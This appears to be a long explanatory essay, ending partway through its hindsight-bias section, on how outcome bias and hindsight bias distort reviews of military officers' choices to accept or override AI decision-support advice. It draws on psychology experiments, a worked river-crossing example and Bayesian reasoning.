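# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging military decisions to accept or override AI advice

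## Decisions, results and the choice to accept or override AI advice

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision after learning its result. Outcome bias means rating the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. For example, people rate a surgeon's decision to recommend a risky operation lower if the patient dies than if the patient recovers, even when the odds and the reasoning are identical. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable a result was once it is known. Someone who knows that an attack came from the north rereads the earlier intelligence reports and thinks they pointed north more clearly than they did.

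Most experiments on outcome bias and hindsight bias come from medicine, law and other civilian fields. These biases now also matter in military headquarters because officers there have begun to take advice from AI systems. When a commander, training team or investigator later judges whether an officer was right to accept or override that advice, they usually know what happened. Few experiments test how military personnel judge decisions about AI advice when they know the results, so conclusions about officers rest largely on findings from other settings.

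### What the software gives an officer

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person recommendations, which the person may accept or reject. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of military systems: they take in many kinds of data, generate information tailored to each user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps in carrying out a decision, share their picture of the situation with other headquarters, and connect to the systems that already run supply or artillery. The advice is part of the information generated for each user, so its form depends on the user's job. A corps fires officer, who plans artillery and missile strikes, gets a prioritized list of likely threats and a suggestion of which unit should engage them. A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for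 resupply.

COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, is a current example of a planning tool built on a language model. COA stands for course of action, the Army's term for a candidate plan. Officers tell the software what they intend, partly by drawing on a shared map, and use it to generate and compare options. The tool was part of a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It is still experimental, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

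At least one field unit has been more cautious. During an April 2026 training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI to help draft its orders and process more than 25,000 battlefield reports, but not for courses of action. Its commander told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). Three of the brigade's staff officers, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, defend the same limit on grounds of command responsibility, arguing that people should decide where to mass combat power and what the reserve does. Other staffs do use models for such questions. A military publication carried by DVIDS (2026), the Pentagon's media service, includes a sample prompt for identifying the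 most likely enemy course of action from the intelligence so far.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American targeting aid. In the process described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), image-recognition software highlights images, intelligence analysts review them, decision-makers choose targets, the chain of command approves a strike, and analysts then examine the damage. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of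 Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

Accepting AI advice means acting on it, by approving a target the software put forward or publishing the plan it recommended. Overriding it means acting against it, by dismissing the target or putting the reserve somewhere else. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that the college now covers "human override of outputs" in two hours of basic AI instruction before a planning wargame. There may be little time to use that skill in the field. Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make a thousand decisions an hour "choosing and dismissing targets", in Probasco's phrase, or one every 3.6 seconds.

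Some decisions to reject AI output are easy to judge. The staff at Fort Polk found wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Anyone with the original order and a map could confirm such mistakes immediately. A decision to reject a forecast of where the enemy will attack is harder to judge, because nobody can check the forecast until the attack comes.

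A reliance decision is a single choice to accept or override a recommendation, and an observer can learn from it only when the person and the software disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. If an officer already wanted to keep the reserve in the north and the AI recommends the same, keeping it there doesn't show how much the advice influenced the decision.

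Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured reliance in much this way. They had 236 West Point cadets identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them revise their answers. They were testing for automation bias, which is over-reliance on automated advice, and algorithm aversion, which is unwarranted distrust of it. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of comparable members of the public. In an experiment that Shereshevsky (2026) describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. Both studies examine the person who receives the advice, whereas outcome bias and hindsight bias affect whoever later judges that person's choice.

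### A good decision with a bad result

The result of a decision is what happened afterwards, which depends partly on chance. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the person knew, or could have found out, at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) call this distinction basic to all decision analysts. They quote one analyst, Ward Edwards, who regards every real decision as a bet to be judged by the stakes and the odds.

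In a hypothetical example, a division defends a northern and a southern river crossing, and the enemy will attack one of them. The division has one reserve, a force kept back to reinforce the point of attack. An AI planning aid advises holding the reserve at the northern crossing. The operations officer, who has recent reports that the aid lacks, estimates a 35% chance of a northern attack and sends the reserve south. The attacked crossing will hold if the reserve is there and fall otherwise, and losing either crossing would be equally harmful.

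Let *p* be the chance of a northern attack, and let *N* and *S* be the harm from losing the northern and southern crossings, respectively. Sending the reserve south carries an expected loss of *p* × *N*, and keeping it north carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *S*. If *p* is 0.35 and *N* equals *S*, the expected loss is 0.35 of a crossing for going south and 0.65 for staying north, so going south is clearly better. The override is sound however things turn out, because it has the better expected result on the information available at the time, although it will fail 35% of the time.

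This verdict depends on the two crossings being equally valuable and on the estimate being sound. If the northern crossing were worth more than about 1.86 times the southern one (0.65 divided by 0.35), the officer should have left the reserve where the aid advised. If one radio call to an outpost could have settled the matter, failing to make it would count against the decision, because the quality of a decision depends partly on what the officer could have found out. The aid may have given reasonable advice based on its older data.

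| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound choice:** override, reserve goes south | Attack comes in the south (65%). The sound override succeeds. | Attack comes in the north (35%). **The sound override fails.** |
| **Unsound choice:** accept, reserve stays north | Attack comes in the north (35%). **Lucky acceptance.** | Attack comes in the south (65%). The unsound acceptance fails. |

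A lucky acceptance is one that turned out well even though it was the worse choice on the information available at the time. In this example, the northern attack accounts for both misleading cells. The officer who overrode the aid lost a crossing because of it, and an officer who had the same reports but accepted the aid's advice would have looked wise. If the aid had the better information, the rows would swap labels. Overriding it on a hunch would then be unsound, though it might also turn out well by luck.

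Research on human reliance on AI usually classifies decisions by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews definitions under which accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts every trial of its experiment by whether the participant followed the AI and whether the AI was right. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, with correct advice overridden in 20.8% and incorrect advice in 9.7%. These figures don't show how many of the people who overrode correct advice had good grounds for it. The operations officer whose sound override failed would be counted with someone who had not read the reports. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by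 whether the person followed whichever was expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how bad a wrong choice was. If the chance of a northern attack had been 49%, the two placements would have been nearly equally good, but at 5% keeping the reserve north would have been a serious mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance errors by the expected payoff lost.

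### How the two biases come apart

Suppose the attack comes in the north and the crossing falls. One reviewer has the officer's notes, agrees that 35% was the right estimate and that the south was the better bet, and still marks the officer down because of the loss. This is outcome bias without hindsight bias, since the reviewer's estimate of the odds has not changed. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to isolate this effect. They told undergraduates the odds that the decision-maker had faced, in medical cases and money gambles, so the result gave them no further information about the probabilities. The students still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Applying this finding to officers reviewing decisions about AI advice is an extrapolation, although the mechanism is not specific to medicine.

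A second reviewer rereads the same notes after the attack and concludes that a northern attack had looked 45% likely, an overestimate of ten points caused by hindsight bias. Because 45% is below half, the reviewer still judges the override sound and gives it the same rating it would have received after a success, so there is no outcome bias. Had the estimate risen to 60%, the override would have looked like a blunder, and hindsight bias would have affected the rating. Baron and Hershey allow that a result can affect the rating either through the judged probabilities or directly, and they expect that the two effects can add up outside the laboratory.

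Reviewers can sometimes legitimately use the result to judge a decision. A reviewer who cannot see the officer's reports may reasonably take a northern attack as some evidence that the reports were weaker than the officer maintains. Baron and Hershey allow for this by distinguishing what only the decision-maker knew from what the judge also knows. The less the judge can see of the decision-maker's information, the more the judge can properly infer from the result. People can also use results to learn the odds in similar future cases, but this takes a run of comparable decisions, which an officer rarely gets for choices like the placement of a reserve.

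### Why military choices are hard to grade

A division may commit its reserve only once in a battle. An officer whose decisions succeed 65% of the time has a 28% chance of failing in at least two of the next three, if the cases are independent, so a short record is weak evidence of skill. Targeting produces far more decisions, as the thousands of strikes in the Iran campaign show, but the result of each also depends on its own mix of weather, weapon faults and enemy movement. The 65% figure in the reserve example combines all these chance factors, whereas in real operations they arise over dozens of steps, and a good plan can fail at any of them.

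The officer decides on partial information, only some of which is recorded for the reviewer. If the operations officer received the fresh reports by radio and nobody wrote them down, no one can later reconstruct the 35%. The software's reliability is often just as hard to establish. Lajeunesse and his co-authors warn of "hidden confidence", meaning polished text that gives no sign of its own errors. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official told Defense One that keeping track of how every AI agent performs is a major challenge. Without knowing how often an aid errs, the officer and the reviewer can hardly judge how much weight its advice should carry.

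Reviewers seldom know what would have happened if the officer had chosen otherwise, so they imagine it. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, the experimenters could reveal how the rejected option turned out, and students thought better of a choice when the rejected option had done badly. After a northern attack, a reviewer who pictures the reserve at the northern crossing, beating the enemy back, may be overlooking that a real enemy might have attacked there because it saw the reserve leave, and would have gone south if the reserve had stayed. The worked example excludes this possibility by fixing the chance of a northern attack at 35% wherever the reserve stands.

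In targeting, the decisions whose results remain unknown are mostly overrides. When an officer accepts a nominated target, a strike follows and analysts assess the damage, but dismissing the target leaves no strike to assess. If the building was a barracks, the mistake may surface later, when troops from it attack. But quite possibly nobody will ever find out that an override saved the people inside a clinic.

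## Outcome bias: how results change the rating of a decision

Research on outcome bias still builds on five experiments that Baron and Hershey published in 1988, in which the raters knew the odds. The experiments were small and used only students, but researchers have cited them well over a thousand times, and much of the later work reuses their cases.

### Five experiments with students

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to give up a job he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in the other. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite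 decision would be inexcusable") through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking.

Students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after good results than after bad ones. The gap was wider when a physician made the decision (0.80) than when the patient did (0.48). In one pair, students rated a doctor who ordered a worthless test about the same whether or not the patient was later cured.

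Each student rated both versions of a case, spaced well apart. The successful version got the higher rating in 44% of the pairs and the lower in 9%, and the two ratings were identical in 46%. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates how strongly a result affects someone who sees only one version, as a real reviewer does.

Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken results into account, yet they had rated decisions higher when they succeeded, by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points. The sample is tiny, but it gives a reason not to rely on a reviewer's word that the result made no difference.

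In a medical case, a student may suspect that the surgeon knew something about the particular patient. The third experiment removed that doubt by having 40 students read about money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale that now ran from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. Across four such pairs, the gap averaged 9.9 points. It should have been zero, because the odds were known and the students could learn nothing about the man's judgment from the result of one spin.

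Students may have marked down the doctors whose patients died because they blamed clumsy surgery, so in the fourth experiment Baron and Hershey stated that the deciding physician never performed the operation. They also left out the decision ratings of anyone who said afterwards that results should count. The gap in ratings between good and bad results shrank to 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. The 29 students also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, on a scale where 50 meant the middle of the American profession and 100 the top. A good result raised the prediction by 3.4 points. That shift is small, but it came from single cases in which the students had all the relevant facts. For an officer whose promotion depends on superiors' estimates of future performance, such predictions could matter more than the rating of any one decision.

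The last experiment tested whether raters would favor a good result over a good decision. Students in a class of 111 imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. The ordinary deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown share of red cards. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck holds few red ones, but it makes less sense after a red card. The classmate who lost and switched had therefore decided better than the one who won and switched, but the raters preferred the one who won. After two wins, 13 raters became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest, about half of each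 group, did not change their minds.

### The same gap in larger samples

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each participant saw only one version of the case. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about who had made it, how many patients die from the operation and how this operation had gone.

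The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a successful operation and 0.45 after a failed one. When a patient made the same decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Divided by the spread of individual ratings (Cohen's *d*), the gaps are 1.10 and 0.77. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Even after a failure, the average stayed above zero, so participants as a group still leaned towards calling the decision correct. They also disagreed much more about the physician after a failure, with ratings almost twice as spread out as after a success. If the pattern carries over to the military, the rating an officer receives from a single reviewer after a bad result would depend heavily on who the reviewer is.

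Nearly all of the students Baron and Hershey questioned in 1988 said that results should not count, but most participants in the replication said that they should. Their answers to whether they should take the result into account averaged more than 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 said that results should be left out, and they still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success (*d* = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from small to large. Most of the other participants had applied a standard they were prepared to defend, so a reminder to disregard the result might not have changed their ratings.

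*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a still larger sample, 2,058 American adults, to find out whether language models can imitate individual people. In one question, participants used the scale from −3 to 3 to rate a physician's decision to operate. The ratings averaged 1.66 among those who read that the operation succeeded and 0.88 among those who read that the patient died. When the same people answered the same version about a month later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

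The two versions also differed in the stated risk of dying from the operation, which was 8% in the successful case and 2% in the fatal one. Raters who considered only the odds would therefore have scored the decision that ended in death higher. This difference in risk should have narrowed the gap of 0.78 points, so the result alone presumably counted for more than that. That would fit the gap of 1.36 points that Aiyer and colleagues found when both versions carried an 8% risk, though the two groups of participants may differ in other ways too. Taken at face value, the survey shows that a good result can outweigh a real difference in the quality of two decisions.

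Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, answer as each participant would, based on that person's other answers. The simulated participants approved of the operation whatever its result. This may only reflect greater trust in doctors than the real participants had, so it is poor evidence that software would review decisions more fairly. The simulated participants were also far more favourable towards a risky vaccine than the real ones were.

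### Professionals as raters

Officers' decisions are reviewed by other officers, who know the work. The nearest well-studied equivalent is doctors reviewing doctors. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, either temporarily or permanently. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

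When the researchers changed a temporary injury into a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. Every version ended badly for the patient, so the reviewers were responding to how severe the harm was, not only to whether there was any. Some of them may have taken a permanent injury as a hint of a lapse that the case summary left out, which would be a reasonable inference rather than a bias. Unlike the roulette wheel experiment, this one cannot distinguish that inference from outcome bias.

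None of these experiments included raters who learned no result at all, so they cannot show whether good results raise ratings or bad results lower them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added such a group. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to judge four cases in which the quality of care ranged by design from excellent to poor. Each doctor read a good result, a bad result or none. In three of the cases, the share of doctors who called the care adequate depended on the result:

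| Case and intended quality of care | No result | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 8% | 24% | 5% |

Most doctors approved of the good care before they knew the outcome, so a good result could raise approval only a little, while a bad one cut it almost in half. Few approved of the poor care, so a bad result could lower approval only a little, while a good one tripled it from 8% to 24%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. If officers judge in the same way, failure will lower the rating of a sound override more than success will raise it, and the reverse will hold for an unsound acceptance.

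In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and the result made no detectable difference to the doctors' ratings. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised that a bad result would be rare in this case, whichever version they had read. By analogy, the result should not sway a reviewer's rating of an officer who rejected AI output because it contained an invented unit name. Rejecting a forecast because of a few reports is closer to the abdominal pain case.

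Results can also affect whether a trainee's reasoning gets a passing grade. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam grade the reasoning in six written cases from 1 to 10, where 6 is the pass mark. In every case the trainee settled on one diagnosis without testing for another plausible one. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lungs. The average grade was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the pass mark, when the overlooked illness turned out to be the real one. The supervisors then wrote feedback and graded again, and the second grades were no different.

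Outcome bias may be weaker in senior reviewers. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 181 American doctors and medical students on simple bets and on decisions to have surgery. In the bets, a friend gives up a certain $10 to gamble on a coin flip. Summed over three pairs of bets, the preference for winners averaged 1.8 points out of a possible 12 among students and 0.6 among attending physicians, the most senior group. People who showed more bias on the bets also tended to show more on the surgery cases.

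This evidence only weakly supports leaving the grading to senior officers. In Liaw and colleagues' statistical models, a higher professional level was associated with less bias, but greater age was associated with more, and the models explained only about a tenth of the variation between people. The age data also look unreliable, because an implausible number of medical students gave their age as 56 or over. The surgery cases described different patients having different operations, so their ratings could differ for reasons unrelated to the result. In the Dutch study, years of experience made no difference. Liaw and colleagues suggest that seniority may have an effect because senior doctors have learned over their careers to discount luck, or because they are just surer of their first impressions. A reviewer who is just surer of their first impressions would resist being swayed by the result,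 but might also resist good evidence.

### How the result gets into the rating

Outcome bias arises partly because the result affects which arguments a rater notices. A death during surgery, for example, draws attention to the risk of death, which was already an argument against operating. A rater who then tries to ignore the result and reconsider the case will still have that argument foremost in mind. To test this, Baron and Hershey had 41 students rate how important various arguments were to each decision, such as the possibility that the operation would succeed and be better than ten more years in pain. When physicians decided on surgery, the students gave the arguments in favour relatively more weight after a success. When patients made the decision, or when the question was whether to order a test, the result changed the ratings of the decision but not the weights given to the arguments.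 Baron and Hershey could not explain this discrepancy and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the bias.

The Rotterdam supervisors' feedback suggests something similar. About 97% of their comments were about the steps of the diagnosis, yet they made an average of 2.35 criticisms per case after a bad result and 1.80 after a good one. The trainee had made the same omission in both versions, so the extra criticisms may have been fair. The supervisors were less inclined to look for faults, or to write them down, when the patient recovered.

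Something similar could easily happen in a review of the reserve decision. After a northern attack, a reviewer might write that the operations officer gave the aid's forecast too little weight and relied on unconfirmed reports. Both criticisms would have been just as valid after a southern attack, but nobody would have thought to make them. A written review can therefore discuss only the officer's reasoning and still reach its verdict because of the result.

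Habit probably contributes as well. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, and Baron and Hershey think people learn this as a rule and keep applying it where it no longer helps. A few of their students seemed to regard luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

Outcome bias does not require strong feelings about harm, though they may contribute to it. A student in the same research refused to respect "doctors who are responsible for people's death", and the anaesthesiologists judged more harshly when the injury was permanent. But on the same 60-point scale, results moved the ratings of surgery by 4 to 5 points and the ratings of gambles over a few hundred dollars by almost 10. The comparison is rough because the cases and the students differed, but it gives no sign that the bias depends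 on a death. These experiments do not show whether deaths in combat would make it worse.

Aiyer and colleagues asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was higher after a success (6.01) than after a failure (5.51), but this difference did not account for the gap in how participants rated the decision. Participants who read about a success were also more inclined to believe that most people would have chosen the operation, and this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the bias in an exploratory analysis.

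That finding may matter for AI advice, because armed forces have had little time to settle when an officer should override it. A reviewer who is unsure of normal practice may infer it from the result, and decide after a failed crossing that any competent officer would have listened to the aid. Applying the finding to AI is speculative. But in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, a study that used officers as raters, Lipshitz and Barak worked from the hypothesis that results have more influence when norms conflict and less when norms are clear.

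### Whether it is a bias at all

Rating a decision by its result is a bias only if the result gives the rater no new information. In real reviews, results often do provide new information. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by results is justified, and criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that such judgments are biased. They had already acknowledged in their 1988 paper that a result is evidence about things the judge cannot see.

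The reserve example can show how strong a clue the result is. Suppose a reviewer knows that the officer overrode the aid and sent the reserve south, but cannot see the reports behind that choice. If the reports put the chance of a northern attack at 35%, the override was sound and had a 65% chance of success. If they put it at 65%, the override was unsound and had a 35% chance of success. Before learning the result, the reviewer considers the two possibilities equally likely.

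Imagine 200 such overrides, of which 100 are sound and 100 unsound. Of the sound ones 35 fail, and of the unsound ones 65 fail. That makes 100 failures, 35 of which were sound decisions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.35

One failure should therefore lower the reviewer's probability that the override was sound from 50% to 35%, and one success should raise it to 65%. A reviewer is right to think somewhat less of the officer after the crossing falls.

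How much a result should change the reviewer's rating depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. The officer's log may contain the reports, but the reviewer may see a 10% chance that the officer made them up afterwards and that the override was unsound. The reviewer then starts with a 90% probability that the override was sound, and a failure lowers it only to about 83%. If the reviewer has all the information and can follow the reasoning, the starting probability is 100% or 0%, and no result can change it. Baron and Hershey accept that results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their judges, as an officer under investigation may.

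The gap between the options' chances of success also matters. If a sound choice succeeds 51% of the time and an unsound one 49%, a reviewer who thought a choice 50% likely to be sound should lower that estimate only to 49% after a failure. If the figures are 95% and 5%, the same failure should lower it to 5%. Results are therefore most informative about clearly good or bad choices, which a reviewer can often recognise by other means, and least informative about close calls, where reviewers are likely to disagree.

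Raanan Lipshitz, who co-wrote the study with officers, argues in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that this defence of judging by results rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if A implies B, and B is true, then A must be true. Here the reasoning is that bad decisions tend to end badly and this decision ended badly, so it was a bad decision. The objection is fair against a reviewer who treats a failure as proof of a bad decision, since 35 of the 100 failures in the example came from sound overrides. It does not apply to a reviewer who only lowers the probability that the override was sound from 50% to 35%. Lipshitz also maintains that researchers can study judgment by results without first deciding whether it is a bias. That is surely right for some purposes. An officer who loses a command after a failed override has the same reason to be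 cautious next time, whether or not the reviewer's inference was valid.

The Bayesian defence does not explain the results of the gambles, because the students knew the odds of the wheel and had nothing left to infer. It mostly fails to explain the bypass case too. Baron and Hershey concede that some raters may not have believed what they read about the physician's information, but reply that the rating is still biased if those raters had no good reason for disbelief. The defence is more plausible for the coin bets, because Liaw and colleagues never told their raters that the coin was fair. They point out that a win could then count as slight evidence that the bet was better than it looked. In the reviews by anaesthesiologists and emergency physicians, an unknown part of the effect may be legitimate inference about details missing from the written cases.

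The experiments concern how people rate the quality of a decision, which is a separate issue from blame. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, partly because severe harm is a clue to negligence and partly because a simple rule may set clearer precedents. A commander could accept that argument and relieve an officer after a disaster while still recording that the decision was sound.

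A reviewer can also count the same failure twice. The loss of the crossing may make the officer's reports look weaker than they would have looked after a success, and the reviewer may then lower the grade again because failures are evidence of bad decisions. The proper discount of seven percentage points in the log example assumed that the 90% estimate was formed without regard to the result.

When an officer and an AI aid disagree, the records may cover the AI's reasons better than the officer's. Suppose the software stores its forecast and the data behind it, but nobody recorded the officer's radio reports. A reviewer can then see good reasons for accepting the advice, whatever happened next, but has to guess at the reasons for overriding it. If the reviewer therefore starts with a 90% probability that an acceptance was sound and a 50% probability that an override was, the same failure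 lowers the first by 7 percentage points and the second by 15. Even a reviewer with no outcome bias would hold the failure more heavily against the officer who overrode the aid, purely because of the difference in records.

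## Hindsight bias: how results change what seems to have been foreseeable

In the bypass and roulette experiments, the researchers told raters the odds. Someone reviewing a real override has to estimate from logs and testimony how likely the attack looked beforehand, and knowing where the attack came distorts that estimate. Psychologists have studied this distortion since 1975, and Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on it in *Hindsight Bias*.

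### The Gurkha war and Nixon's trips

Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, gave students a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The facts pointed both ways. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited raiding, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only this. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the light of the passage. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, gives these averages for groups of 20:

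| Outcome | Estimate by readers told no outcome | Estimate by readers told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Each of the 24 reported outcomes seemed more likely to the people who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase for a British victory was the largest of the 24, so it overstates the typical effect.

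The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. In one class, the remark about sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. The first group saw the reverses as the lesson that had won the British the war.

Next, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This last task is the closest to a reviewer's, because a reviewer also has to judge what somebody else could have foreseen.

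Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the chances of 15 possible events on each trip. Later they tried to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias for events they believed had happened, remembering higher probabilities than they had given. Richards Heuer describes the study in a chapter on hindsight published by the CIA (1999), and adds that the bias was weaker when people were asked after only two weeks. An officer who first explains an override to an investigator months later may honestly misremember the original estimate in the same way.

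### How large the bias is

The average effect across many studies is modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the result will give a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61% of the time. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analyzed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. They called this small and calculated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of result people learned about.

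Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as how far apart two cities are. The analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for case histories, which resemble a military review more closely. Both averages are well below the gaps that Aiyer and colleagues found in ratings of the bypass decision, although probabilities and ratings are different measures.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Hindsight Bias*, registered their plan in advance, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The catalogue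 lists a second failure, from 2024, but its title and main finding are so similar to those of the 2025 paper that it may describe the same data. The bias is too well documented in other experiments for one failure to overturn it, but a short text about an unfamiliar war evidently does not always produce it.

Military expertise may not protect a reviewer from hindsight bias. The 1991 analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 analysis, which used a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation.

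### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight bias can mean misremembering one's own forecast, or thinking that the event had to happen or that one could have seen it coming. *How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) found that, in studies of political elections, memory errors and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes moved in opposite directions. A reviewer who remembers an earlier forecast perfectly may therefore still believe that the operations officer should have expected the attack.

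The memory error arises because people rebuild an old estimate from what they know now. Learning a result strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it and leaves the rest inactive. This seems to be a side effect of ordinary learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier experiments in which people who learned the true values of some objects then misremembered their guesses about other objects of the same kind, but also became better at estimating new ones.

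Events seem inevitable in hindsight because people explain them. People readily accept that the future could go many ways, but once they know the ending, they look for a chain of causes that leads to it and overlook chance. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story, the stronger the bias. Even a surprising result can come to seem inevitable once people find a neat explanation. Imagining a different outcome can weaken this impression, but tends to strengthen it when the alternative depends on one conspicuous cause. A reviewer who thinks "If the reserve had stayed north, the crossing would have held" recognizes that events could have gone differently, but also has a single, satisfying reason why they didn't.

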